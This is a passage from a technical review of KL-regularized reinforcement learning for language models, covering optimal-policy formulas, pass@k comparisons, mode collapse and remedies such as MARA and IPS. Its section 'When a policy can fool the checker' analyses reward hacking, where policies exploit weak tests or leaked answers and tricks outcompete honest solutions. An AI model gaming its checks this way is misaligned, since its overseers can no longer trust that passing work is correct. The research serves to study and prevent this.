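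The same β can also have different effects in different algorithms. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges the reward's gradient but not the penalty's. For a question that the policy gets right 1% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the division increases the reward's weight relative to the penalty tenfold. In the two-answer model with β = 1, the success rate rises from 1% to only 2.7% without the division, but to about 15% with it.

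*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* tested this combination in small models, as part of a study of twelve changes to a training recipe, with 70 runs per setting. It used β = 1 as a stress test and measured how many successful groups of samples a run needed to learn. Runs with both the penalty and the divided advantage needed about as many as runs with neither, as one would expect if the two changes offset each other.

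### Variety and accuracy in a planning task

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies a task small enough to analyse mathematically. The model has to write a valid path from a given starting node to a given target node in a directed graph. Many pairs of nodes have several valid paths, so the researchers could measure the variety of correct answers as well as accuracy.

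Their main experiments used a graph of 100 nodes, with a 15% chance of a link from any node to any other. The model was a transformer with a single layer and a single attention head. It first learned from ten random paths for each training pair, which covered about a fifth of all connected pairs. RL then gave a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 for an invalid one, with or without a KL penalty toward the supervised model. (The penalty weight is λ in the paper and β here.)

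Without the penalty, the policy reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but kept losing variety. The average number of different correct paths in 100 samples for the same pair eventually fell to one. Accuracy on new pairs first improved and then declined. With the penalty, the policy kept producing many different paths, but its training accuracy levelled off below 100%. A larger β meant more variety and lower training accuracy. The penalty reduced overfitting, but it also limited the possible gain on new pairs.

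A policy's paths can become less varied even when they are all correct. Suppose a policy uses two valid paths equally often and each earns a reward of 1. Whenever the policy samples one of them, the update makes that path slightly more likely. These updates cancel on average, but chance imbalances build up, and without a penalty nothing corrects them. Wang and colleagues prove that once the policy has stopped choosing wrong nodes, its expected divergence from an even spread over the valid nodes never falls.

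The proof assumes that the trainer doesn't subtract an average reward. GRPO subtracts one, so a group of entirely correct answers causes no update, and the drift would stop once the policy always answers correctly. Variety could still fall before then, while groups contain both right and wrong answers.

With the penalty, Wang and colleagues show that the policy settles on a version of the Gibbs formula at each node. Apart from nodes that it has dropped altogether, the probability of choosing next node k is proportional to

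π_ref(k) exp(s(k)/β)

where s(k) is the chance that the path turns out valid after going to k. Suppose that the reference goes to two good nodes 30% and 10% of the time and to dead ends the remaining 60%. If good nodes always lead to valid paths, then at β = 0.5 the optimal policy still goes wrong 17% of the time. At β = 0.2 it goes wrong only 1% of the time. In both cases it picks the first good node three times as often as the second.

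The formula therefore allows a small penalty to give high accuracy and preserve variety. The trade-off in the experiments probably depends partly on how training reaches the optimum. A weak penalty takes longer to correct chance imbalances, so variety may disappear in a finite run even though the optimum preserves it. The result also depends on the reference, because if the reference rarely takes a good route, the penalty keeps that route from disappearing but makes it harder to learn.

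Besides the penalty, Wang and colleagues tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each next step instead of directly reinforcing sampled paths. With rewards for individual steps, it also kept producing varied paths and was significantly more accurate on new pairs than the policy-gradient model, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when they rewarded only complete valid paths. They confirmed the main patterns in Blocksworld, a planning benchmark about stacking coloured blocks, but results from a one-layer model give little indication of how large these effects are in a large language model.

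### Moving the reference and relaxing the penalty

Developers can also keep a penalty but periodically replace its reference policy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and replaced its reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which divided the run into 26 periods. If each period reached its exact optimum, 26 periods at β = 0.001 would be equivalent to one period at β ≈ 0.00004. Training probably stops well short of the optimum in each period, and DeepSeek's penalty differs slightly from the one this calculation assumes, but the resets still weaken an already small penalty over the whole run.

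DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in training that reset the reference, but the rise doesn't show how much the resets contributed. Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference usually worked better than keeping it fixed, but their rewards came from reward models. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long RL runs, also resets its reference. Ma and colleagues cite it as evidence that a KL penalty can help balance trying new responses (exploration) with reinforcing ones that already work (exploitation).

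Another option is to relax the penalty only at critical tokens, the few choices that decide whether an answer is right, as Vassoyan and colleagues proposed in 2025. Suppose the reference makes the right choice at one such token 0.1% of the time, and this choice alone determines the reward. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy makes the right choice 13% of the time. Halving the penalty at that token raises this to 96%, while the rest of the response stays under the full penalty. However, it is hard to identify the critical tokens. A trainer could relax the penalty wherever the reference is uncertain, but this would miss tokens where the reference gives a wrong choice high probability.

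Ma and colleagues replace the KL penalty with corrections from an *online refiner*, which is the reference model with its weights fixed. The refiner receives the question and the policy's response, and is prompted to copy a good response word for word and to fix a bad one with as few changes as possible. In the programming experiments, it also receives the reward. The trainer adds a supervised loss that teaches the policy to write the corrected version, but only if the correction earns a higher reward than the original. Corrections meet this condition less often as the policy improves.

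In one example, the policy's program compiled but failed its tests because of an indexing error, and received a reward of −0.3. The refiner fixed the error, and the new version received a reward of 1.

They compared the refiner with DAPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model. Average accuracy on four programming benchmarks rose from 25.2% to 29.3% with DAPO and to 33.0% with the refiner. The paper describes this as a 30.8% relative improvement over DAPO, but that figure is relative to the untrained model, and the improvement over DAPO is about 13%. The refiner increased training time by 48%, from 17.8 to 26.3 hours.

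The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a better constraint. The refiner gets a second attempt at every problem, and its successful attempts become extra training data. A fairer test would give DAPO the same additional compute, for example by letting it sample more responses. The settings also list a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the DAPO baseline, although DAPO normally has no KL penalty. If the baseline used one, the comparison provides little evidence about training without a penalty.

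Ma and colleagues' earlier finding that training collapsed without any constraint also needs a caveat. They deliberately raised the learning rate until PPO with a default KL penalty began to collapse, then tuned the penalty until training was stable. It isn't surprising that an unpenalised run collapsed at such a high rate, and a lower rate might also have stabilised it.

### When a policy can fool the checker

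Verifiable rewards can be wrong often enough to matter. Ivison and colleagues generated thousands of terminal tasks with automatic tests, then used a language model to audit them. The audit flagged 76.4% of the tasks for having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and 10.9% for leaking the answer in files the agent could see at the start. The researchers used the same model to repair the tasks and dropped those it couldn't fix.

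They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on the tasks before and after the repair. The table shows its accuracy on two terminal benchmarks, with standard errors.

| Training tasks | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 ± 1.9 | 20.5 ± 1.7 |
| Before repair | 59.8 ± 1.8 | 27.3 ± 1.4 |
| After repair | 65.6 ± 2.0 | 29.6 ± 1.8 |

Training improved the model even with the flawed tests. Repairing the tests helped further, though the gain on the harder benchmark is within the noise. Ivison and colleagues think the repaired tests gave the model fewer chances to use shortcuts. They didn't repeat the comparison with a KL penalty, so their results don't show whether a penalty would have made up for the flawed tests.

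The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Ackermann and colleagues that used a language model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematics collapsed without a KL penalty but improved with one. A language model is easier to fool than a program that compares two numbers, so the result applies best to checkers that are also easy to fool.

By the Gibbs formula, if an honest solution and a trick earn the same reward, the optimal policy uses them in the same ratio as the reference does, whatever the value of β. The penalty can therefore help on problems that the reference usually solves honestly, but it can hurt on hard problems, where the reference may find a trick more often than an honest solution. If the reference solves a problem honestly once in a million attempts but finds a trick once in a thousand, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy uses the trick about 96% of the time and the honest solution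 only 0.1%.

The penalty also has to be large enough to outweigh any reward advantage of the trick. Suppose the reference is 100 times as likely to try an honest method as a trick, but the honest method passes the tests 95% of the time and the trick always passes. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy still uses the honest method 29 times as often as the trick. At β = 0.01, it uses the trick more often than the honest method, and at β = 0.001, it uses the trick almost exclusively. Penalties small enough to leave long reasoning nearly unrestricted may therefore offer little protection against a trick that earns even slightly more reward.

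## Can training find answers the reference model almost never gives?

Even with no KL penalty (β = 0), the reference policy limits which policies training can reach, because training starts from it and learns only from responses that the current policy samples.

### The odds of sampling a success

Suppose the starting policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of at least one success in n independent samples is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

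| Samples | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16% |
| 160 | 1.6% |
| 1,600 | 15% |
| 16,000 | 80% |

A group of 16 wrong answers gives GRPO no learning signal. A run that passes through its data ten times, with 16 samples per problem each time, draws 160 samples for each problem. If the model's chance of solving each problem is about 1 in 10,000 per sample, the run would produce a correct answer for about 16 out of 1,000 problems.

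Sampling one correct response may not be enough for the model to learn to produce it reliably. If one response in a group of 16 is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong one −0.26. But even if that update doubles the success rate from 0.01% to 0.02%, the next group has only a 0.32% chance of containing another correct response.

The policy can also get better at a problem without solving it during training, because training on other problems changes the same weights. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on this one to 1%, a group of 16 sampled answers will contain at least one correct answer about 15% of the time. The limits in the table apply only to what training can reinforce directly, and the policy can still learn from other problems.

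### Coverage and the cost of exploring

Foster and colleagues, whose coverage coefficient C is roughly the number of reference responses needed to find a good one by chance, count two costs separately: how many responses the learner generates and how many it has rated. They study policies of the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β )

where φ(x, y) is a list of d features of the response and θ gives each feature a weight. A language model with all but its last layer frozen is roughly of this type. In this setting, a rating for one response also gives information about others with similar features.

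An online version of DPO explores *passively*, by learning from whatever answers its current policy happens to produce. If rewards range from 0 to R, it can need at least about min(C, exp(R/β)) ratings. XPO, a variant with a bonus for exploring, needs at most about d²/ε² ratings to get within ε of the best penalised objective, however poor the coverage. But the bonus makes the loss harder to minimise, and nobody has shown that it can be minimised efficiently.

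Good coverage is still necessary if the learner is to find the answer in a reasonable amount of computation. With rewards of at most 1, Foster and colleagues prove that some problems require any algorithm either to have a constant fraction of all possible responses rated, or to generate at least about

min( exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C )

responses. Their proof hides one high-reward response among all the others. The learner can search for weights θ that make this response likely, which is hopeless when there are many features, or it can draw about C responses from the reference until the hidden one appears. At β = 0.05 and d = 8,000, the first two terms are both about 22,000, so if C is 10,000, the learner has to generate on the order of 10,000 responses.

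When coverage is good, the SpannerSampling algorithm keeps the numbers of ratings and generated responses manageable. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference model, but requests ratings only for pairs whose features differ in a way that earlier pairs don't cover. It then alternates between fitting a reward function and collecting new responses. It collects each response by drawing candidates from the reference model and accepting them with probability proportional to exp(estimated reward/β), ignoring the estimate where the ratings provide little information. C affects how many responses the algorithm generates, but not how many ratings it needs.

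The finished policy also takes a lot of compute to run, since each response requires about C draws from the reference model. SpannerSampling therefore suits tasks that rely on expensive human ratings better than tasks with automatic checks.

Foster and colleagues also show that modifying only the training objective can't give the same guarantee in polynomial time. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out a bonus that works well on ordinary problems.

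Exploring one step at a time can take far fewer attempts than sampling complete solutions. Suppose a solution has four steps and the reference gets each one right 10% of the time, so a complete solution appears about once in 10,000 attempts. A learner that could save a correct partial solution and retry only the next step would need about 10 attempts per step, or 40 in total. Foster and colleagues prove a similar gain by also assuming that the best policy has the same simple form at each token. In practice, a good partial solution is hard to recognise when the checker evaluates only the final answer.

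### Do trained models solve fewer problems?

Researchers test whether RL finds new solutions by comparing *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, before and after training. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of samples, and training raises one to 100% but lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 50%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

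Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva science and mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version.

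In a controlled run, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with GRPO and β = 0 on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | New problems, k = 1 | New problems, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
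| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The loss at k = 256 is small next to the gain at k = 1, and most of it comes after step 150. Reinforce++, another algorithm in the same comparison, slightly raised pass@256 instead, from 67.2% to 67.7% on the training problems and from 69.1% to 69.7% on new ones. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 did not prevent the loss. Pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower.

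The trained model also solved few problems that its base model had missed. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a list of about 50 programming problems, training added one problem to those the model could solve and removed four. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes existing solutions more likely but doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning.

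### Gains, losses and rare successes

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, made the same comparison question by question, with more responses per question. They drew up to 8,192 responses per mathematics question and 2,048 per question on other benchmarks. For the 14-billion-parameter models, they halved these limits. In the table, a question counts as solved if at least one response passed.

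| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| AceReason, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Random sampling produces some gains and losses even if nothing has changed. If both models solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, the question has a 23% chance of counting as gained and the same chance of counting as lost. Chance could easily explain the difference between gains and losses for Phi-4, but not for ProRL, which had 163 losses and 36 gains.

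A "gained" question may also have been solvable before training. A model that fails 8,192 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. In principle, a model gives every allowed response some positive probability, so the dispute is about rare solutions rather than impossible ones.

These counts leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles on which ProRL trained and made some of its clearest gains. The next table gives the percentage solved in one attempt and with the largest number of attempts tested.

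| Puzzle | Base, k = 1 | ProRL, k = 1 | Largest k | Base, largest k | ProRL, largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0 | 18 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, 20 nodes | 0 | 88 | 4,096 | 90 | 100 |
| Boxnet | 2 | 10 | 16,384 | 35 | 49 |
| Leg counting | 4 | 28 | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |
| Family relationships | 14 | 84 | 1,024 | 100 | 88 |

The dice puzzles show how much the conclusion depends on k, the number of attempts allowed per question. The base model solved only 54% of the puzzles with 2,048 attempts at each, so for a typical question it succeeded about once in a few thousand attempts. ProRL solved 92% within eight attempts. Wu and colleagues count this as preserving an ability, because the base model also solves every question given enough attempts. Training mainly reduces the number of samples needed for someone who has a checker and enough compute to draw thousands of them,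 but for someone who asks once and can't check the answer, the trained model has gained an ability that the base model lacked.

The losses are harder to explain by the training objective. Wu and colleagues prove that the Gibbs policy for rewards of 0 and 1 can't have a lower pass@k than the reference on any question, since it never makes a correct response less likely. The losses must therefore come from differences between real training and the Gibbs policy. For example, an update for one problem can change the answers to others, and training on only a few samples can reinforce one correct approach until it displaces another.

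### Objections to the comparison

A correct final answer can come from wrong reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. The paper reports that RL improved CoT-Pass@K at every value of K.

Lucky guesses are a serious problem when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would solve 64% of the problems at k = 1,024 and nearly all of them at k = 8,192. Real models' answers aren't uniformly random, but base models give more varied answers than the models trained from them. In 32 samples per question on the 2024 AIME, the entropy of the final answers fell from 2.15 nats for ProRL's base model to 1.24 for ProRL. A model that spreads its wrong answers more widely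 has more chances to hit the right one by accident.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the 2024 AIME, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of six problems that the base model solved, and for four of six that the trained model solved. These samples are small, and programming is a better test because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests. The base models caught up in programming too. On one version of LiveCodeBench, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's base model solved 46.4% of the problems within 2,048 attempts, while ProRL solved 43.0%. Guessing therefore probably inflates the losses in mathematics but doesn't account for all of them.

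Another reply is that earlier runs were too short, or used problems like those the base model had already practised heavily. ProRL was meant to address both problems. Results from work by four of its developers with Wu partly support the reply, since ProRL made lasting gains on some puzzles. But long training doesn't reliably broaden what a model can solve. In a separate run with DAPO, pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from 70% to 73% at several intermediate checkpoints, then ended at 67% after 300 steps.

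### Is RL just sharpening?

*Distribution sharpening* makes the base model's likely responses even more likely, without checking whether they are correct. Mittal and colleagues compared it with learning from a task reward. For sharpening, they used the same RL software but replaced the task reward with log π_base(y|x), which is higher for responses the base model is more likely to write.

They also tested two methods that sharpen without training. Beam search keeps the few most likely partial responses as it generates text. Power sampling approximately samples whole responses in proportion to π_base(y|x)^α. The table gives single-attempt accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with α = 4 for power sampling.

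| Method | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.3 | 23.0 |
| Beam search | 69.2 | 24.6 |
| Power sampling | 65.8 | 30.7 |
| RL on likelihood, stopped early | 63.5 | 25.2 |
| RL on likelihood, last checkpoint | 19.6 | 10.4 |
| RL on task reward, last checkpoint | 66.9 | 27.2 |

The objective causes the collapse in the fifth row. A response's log-probability is a sum of terms that are never positive, so shorter responses tend to score higher, and the policy learns to stop early. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 35%, while a 200-token solution has a probability of less than one in a billion. When Mittal and colleagues made every training response the same length, accuracy on MATH-500 at the last checkpoint was 60.0% instead of 19.6%.

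For this small model, sharpening without training did about as well as RL with the task reward. Beam search did better on MATH-500 and power sampling did better on Minerva. Results from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model are stronger evidence for the task reward. On recent competition problems, RL with the task reward did best and also improved pass@k, while beam search and power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling.

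This result refutes a strong version of the sharpening hypothesis, in which the reward is unnecessary because the base model's most likely answers are already the best ones. It doesn't refute Yue and colleagues' claim, because that claim is about correct answers the base model can already give, including unlikely ones. A policy that learns from the reward to prefer those answers has learned something it couldn't have learned from likelihood alone, but it may not have found a new solution.

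### Changing what training samples

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples. Yue and colleagues raised the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 and found a slightly higher pass@k at large k, although the base model still overtook the trained one. They could run only 220 steps at this setting, so part of the difference may come from shorter training. For a problem with a one-in-10,000 success rate, going from 8 to 32 samples raises the chance of at least one success only from 0.08% to 0.32%.

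Making the policy more random helps only if it leads to different solutions. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, which improved pass@k slightly but didn't close the gap with the base model. Randomness over tokens can even increase while the variety of answers decreases. From the base model to ProRL, average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. A bonus for token entropy could therefore reward new wording without producing any new answers. A bonus for unfamiliar solutions, like XPO's in the theory, would need a way to recognise them.

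Hints address the problem more directly. In the four-step example, including the first three steps in the prompt raises the success rate to 10%, so 81% of groups of 16 contain a success. Once the policy has mastered the last step, the trainer can remove the third step from the hint, and the success rate is again about 10%. Working backwards this way keeps the success rate from falling much below 10%. Hints also let training start partway through a good solution, as the convergence theory of Agarwal and colleagues requires. However, the trainer needs a known solution to take the hints from, and a policy that relies on someone else's opening steps may do worse when it has to continue from its own.

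Easier tasks can provide similar intermediate steps without a worked solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RL can't extend a model's abilities beyond their current limit, because the problems that most require new reasoning also produce no reward. It claims that a curriculum can get past this limit, and proposes a suitable test, which is whether problems the base model failed to solve with a large number of samples become solvable with the same number. A curriculum can work only if skills learned on easier problems transfer to harder ones. If the hard problem needs an idea that never appears in the easier ones, its success rate stays at one in 10,000.

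A model trained on worked solutions with supervised learning doesn't have to discover them itself. Wu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO. On Minerva, DAPO did better with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but supervised training did better with 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.1%, with the base model at 63.2%). DAPO caused a net loss of solvable questions on four of six benchmarks, while supervised training caused no net loss on any of them. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested. Supervised training depends on a person or a stronger model having already solved the problems, so it can't by itself find a solution that nobody has written down.

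## Does staying near the reference preserve variety and earlier abilities?

RL fine-tuning often makes a model's answers more alike, and it can damage skills that the reward doesn't measure. A KL penalty seems like a natural defence against both, because it keeps the model close to a reference that still has its original variety and skills. Whether it preserves variety depends first on whether the best policy under the penalised objective is itself varied.

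### The ratio of two answers

Dividing the Gibbs formula for one answer by the formula for another removes the normalising constant:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ] exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β )

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) build their argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* on this ratio. Answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the reference, so if the reference gives one correct answer 100 times as often as another, the optimum does too, whatever the value of β. Weakening the penalty makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't change the ratio between the correct ones. The same holds for the optimum under a forward KL penalty.

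Small differences in reward can make one answer much more likely than another. Suppose the reference gives two answers equally often and their rewards are 1 and 0.9. With a reverse KL penalty, the optimal policy gives the better answer 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001 the ratio is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, so in practice the policy would never produce the second answer. A forward KL penalty has a weaker effect, but at β = 0.001 its optimum still gives the better answer about 200 times as often.

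When the rarer answer has the higher reward, β determines which answer is more likely. In one of the paper's examples, one answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and the other has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The higher-reward answer is 1.8 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1, and about ten billion times as likely at β = 0.01. A value of β that makes two answers equally likely will rarely do the same for a whole set.

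GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that *mode collapse*, in which a policy concentrates on one or a few of the good answers, is often the correct solution of the stated objective. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference does. The optimum does have this property, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ would practically never be sampled.

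The conclusion is weaker for verifiable rewards. All correct answers usually earn the same reward, so the optimal policy is exactly as varied among them as the reference. In that case, any loss of variety among correct answers must come from training, as do the losses in pass@k.

### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the reward that makes the optimum spread evenly over good responses. They call it mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a reward threshold for a good response. In each batch, the trainer picks as its anchor z the good response with the highest reference probability, and gives every good response y the reward

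r(z) + β log( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) )

Other responses keep their original rewards. In the Gibbs formula, the bonus multiplies a response's probability by π_ref(z)/π_ref(y). This cancels the response's reference probability, π_ref(y), so every good response has the same probability under the new optimum. For the pair at 100 to 1, the bonus is β log 100, which is 0.046 at β = 0.01. Raising the rarer answer's reward from 1 to 1.046 therefore makes the two answers equally likely.

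If each response is equally likely, ideas that can be phrased in more ways get more total probability. Long responses also tend to have very low reference probabilities. A correct response 100 nats less likely than the anchor would get a bonus of 1 at β = 0.01, as much as the reward for being correct, so MARA might encourage rambling or odd wording.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded either answer if the format was right. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs that learned the task ended up giving a single answer. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers almost equally often and followed the format just as well.

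They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chat prompts with a reward model. They added MARA to RLOO, a group-based algorithm. They then scored the model on new prompts with a different reward model and estimated how many of ten responses to each prompt were really different.

| Method | Reward on new prompts | Distinct responses out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 4.01 ± 0.25 |
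| GRPO | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 3.96 ± 0.25 |
| RLOO | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 3.88 ± 0.24 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 4.14 ± 0.23 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.62 ± 0.26 |

The reverse-KL version's gain in variety is no larger than the noise. On another measure, the average distance between the responses' embeddings, neither version improved on GRPO, and all the trained models gave less varied responses than the untrained one.

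The third test was drug discovery, where a model has to find many different high-scoring molecules with 10,000 reward evaluations. In the main comparison, MARA found somewhat more of these than REINVENT, an established RL method (for example, 6,834 against 6,569 on one task). Across all the reported tasks, thresholds and settings, MARA found more in 9 of 12 comparisons, but most of the differences were smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

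### How training loses variety that the optimum keeps

The ratio formula doesn't fully explain the collapse in the experiment with 1 and 2. Both answers earned the same reward, so the optimum would have kept the starting model's mix of the two answers. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred. The others settled on 2, so training must have drifted away from the optimum in at least those runs.

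Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for this kind of drift. They treat each final outcome as a single action with its own logit. If training follows the exact gradient of expected reward, the ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes according to

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is an outcome's probability and a its advantage. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one grows faster and pulls further ahead.

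The effect can be large. Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 30% and 10%, and one wrong answer has the remaining 60%. Solving the equations gives these ratios between the correct answers as accuracy rises.

| Accuracy | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 90% | 8 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 99% | 24 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 74 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

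Both columns maximise the same objective, but the natural gradient in the last column removes the factors p_i and p_j, leaving a_i − a_j, which is zero for equally rewarded answers. The drift therefore comes from the update rule. This contradicts Sinha and colleagues, who attribute the collapse to the expected-reward objective and argue that it happens with any optimisation algorithm. The drift slows as wrong answers disappear. A KL penalty opposes it, but only weakly if β is small. Sampling adds the random drift that Wang and colleagues analysed in their planning task.

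When rewards differ, the objective is to blame after all, since without a penalty both kinds of gradient lead to the highest-reward answers alone.

As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the outcome's share of the sampled group, a method they call inverse probability scaling (IPS). If 12 of 16 responses give one correct answer and 3 give another, their rewards of 1 become 1.33 and 5.33. Each answer then receives a total reward of 16, however often it appears. In the idealised model, training converges to a policy that gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward before scaling.

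In expectation, IPS makes the same update as maximum-likelihood training on outcomes drawn in proportion to their rewards. IPS therefore changes the target, as MARA does, and trains toward it using forward KL. An outcome with half the top reward gets half the top probability, which suits a search for many candidates better than a search for the single best one. IPS requires a way to tell when two responses have the same outcome. If it groups mathematics solutions by their final answer, it won't encourage different methods of reaching that answer.

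Sinha and colleagues tested IPS on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have a known set of valid answers. All methods used a KL penalty toward the pretrained model. The table shows what percentage of the valid answers each trained model found.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D reconstruction | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| GRPO with IPS | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

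These gains are large, but without a score for the untrained model, we can't tell how much of the missing variety GRPO removed and how much the model never had.

Another experiment used a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus ended up going to the first destination almost every time. A policy that chose evenly among all 42 paths would go there 83% of the time, so the number of paths explains only part of the collapse. IPS reached the two destinations about equally often, though it used only a few paths to each. If each path counted as a response, a policy matching MARA's target would also reach the first destination 83% of the time, because the target evens out probability across responses rather than outcomes.

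The evidence from drug discovery is weaker. On one task, IPS found 1,580 molecules above the stricter threshold, while REINVENT found 418. But GX-Chen and colleagues got 1,614 from REINVENT on a task with the same name, threshold and number of evaluations. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the REINVENT baseline in the IPS experiment was weak.

### Does the direction of KL matter?

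The usual description of reverse KL as seeking a single mode and forward KL as covering them all holds when the policy class is too narrow to match the target, as in the earlier example where two choices shared one probability. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a flexible enough policy can match a varied target by minimising either divergence. In their experiments with 1 and 2, ordinary training lost variety with both forward and reverse KL penalties, which is consistent with this.

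*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless attributes the loss of variety in GRPO to reverse KL. It describes policy-gradient training as minimising reverse KL toward a distribution proportional to exp(r/α), as α goes to zero. In that limit, according to the paper, the target contains only the best response. Minimising forward KL toward such a target would lead to the same response, so the paper's derivation supports the diagnosis of GX-Chen and colleagues better than its own.

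Their method, DMPO, adds a second loss to GRPO. Each response in a group gets a target share proportional to exp(r/α) and a policy share based on its average log-probability per token. The loss is the squared difference between the two shares. Squared error treats them symmetrically, so it is neither forward nor reverse KL. Because the policy share uses a per-token average, responses with equal shares can have very different probabilities under the policy. If every token has probability 0.7, for example, a 200-token response has the same average as a 100-token response but is about 3 × 10¹⁵ times less likely.

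DMPO improved solution quality on a set of hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, from 40.1% to 43.9% of a near-optimal standard. This supports the method but doesn't show that the direction of KL caused the improvement.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct comparison in *The Choice of Divergence*. Before training, they sample eight responses to each prompt from the reference model. They put the prompts it nearly always answers correctly into an easy set and the rest into a hard set. On hard prompts, the policy trains on the reward with no divergence penalty. On easy prompts, it gets no reward but minimises a divergence from the reference, using the reference's own correct responses. With forward KL, this amounts to supervised training on answers the model could already produce.

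They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to write SQL database queries. Bird resembles the training data, while Spider is a different set of SQL questions. The last column is the average pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is a symmetric measure related to KL.

| Method | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
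|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
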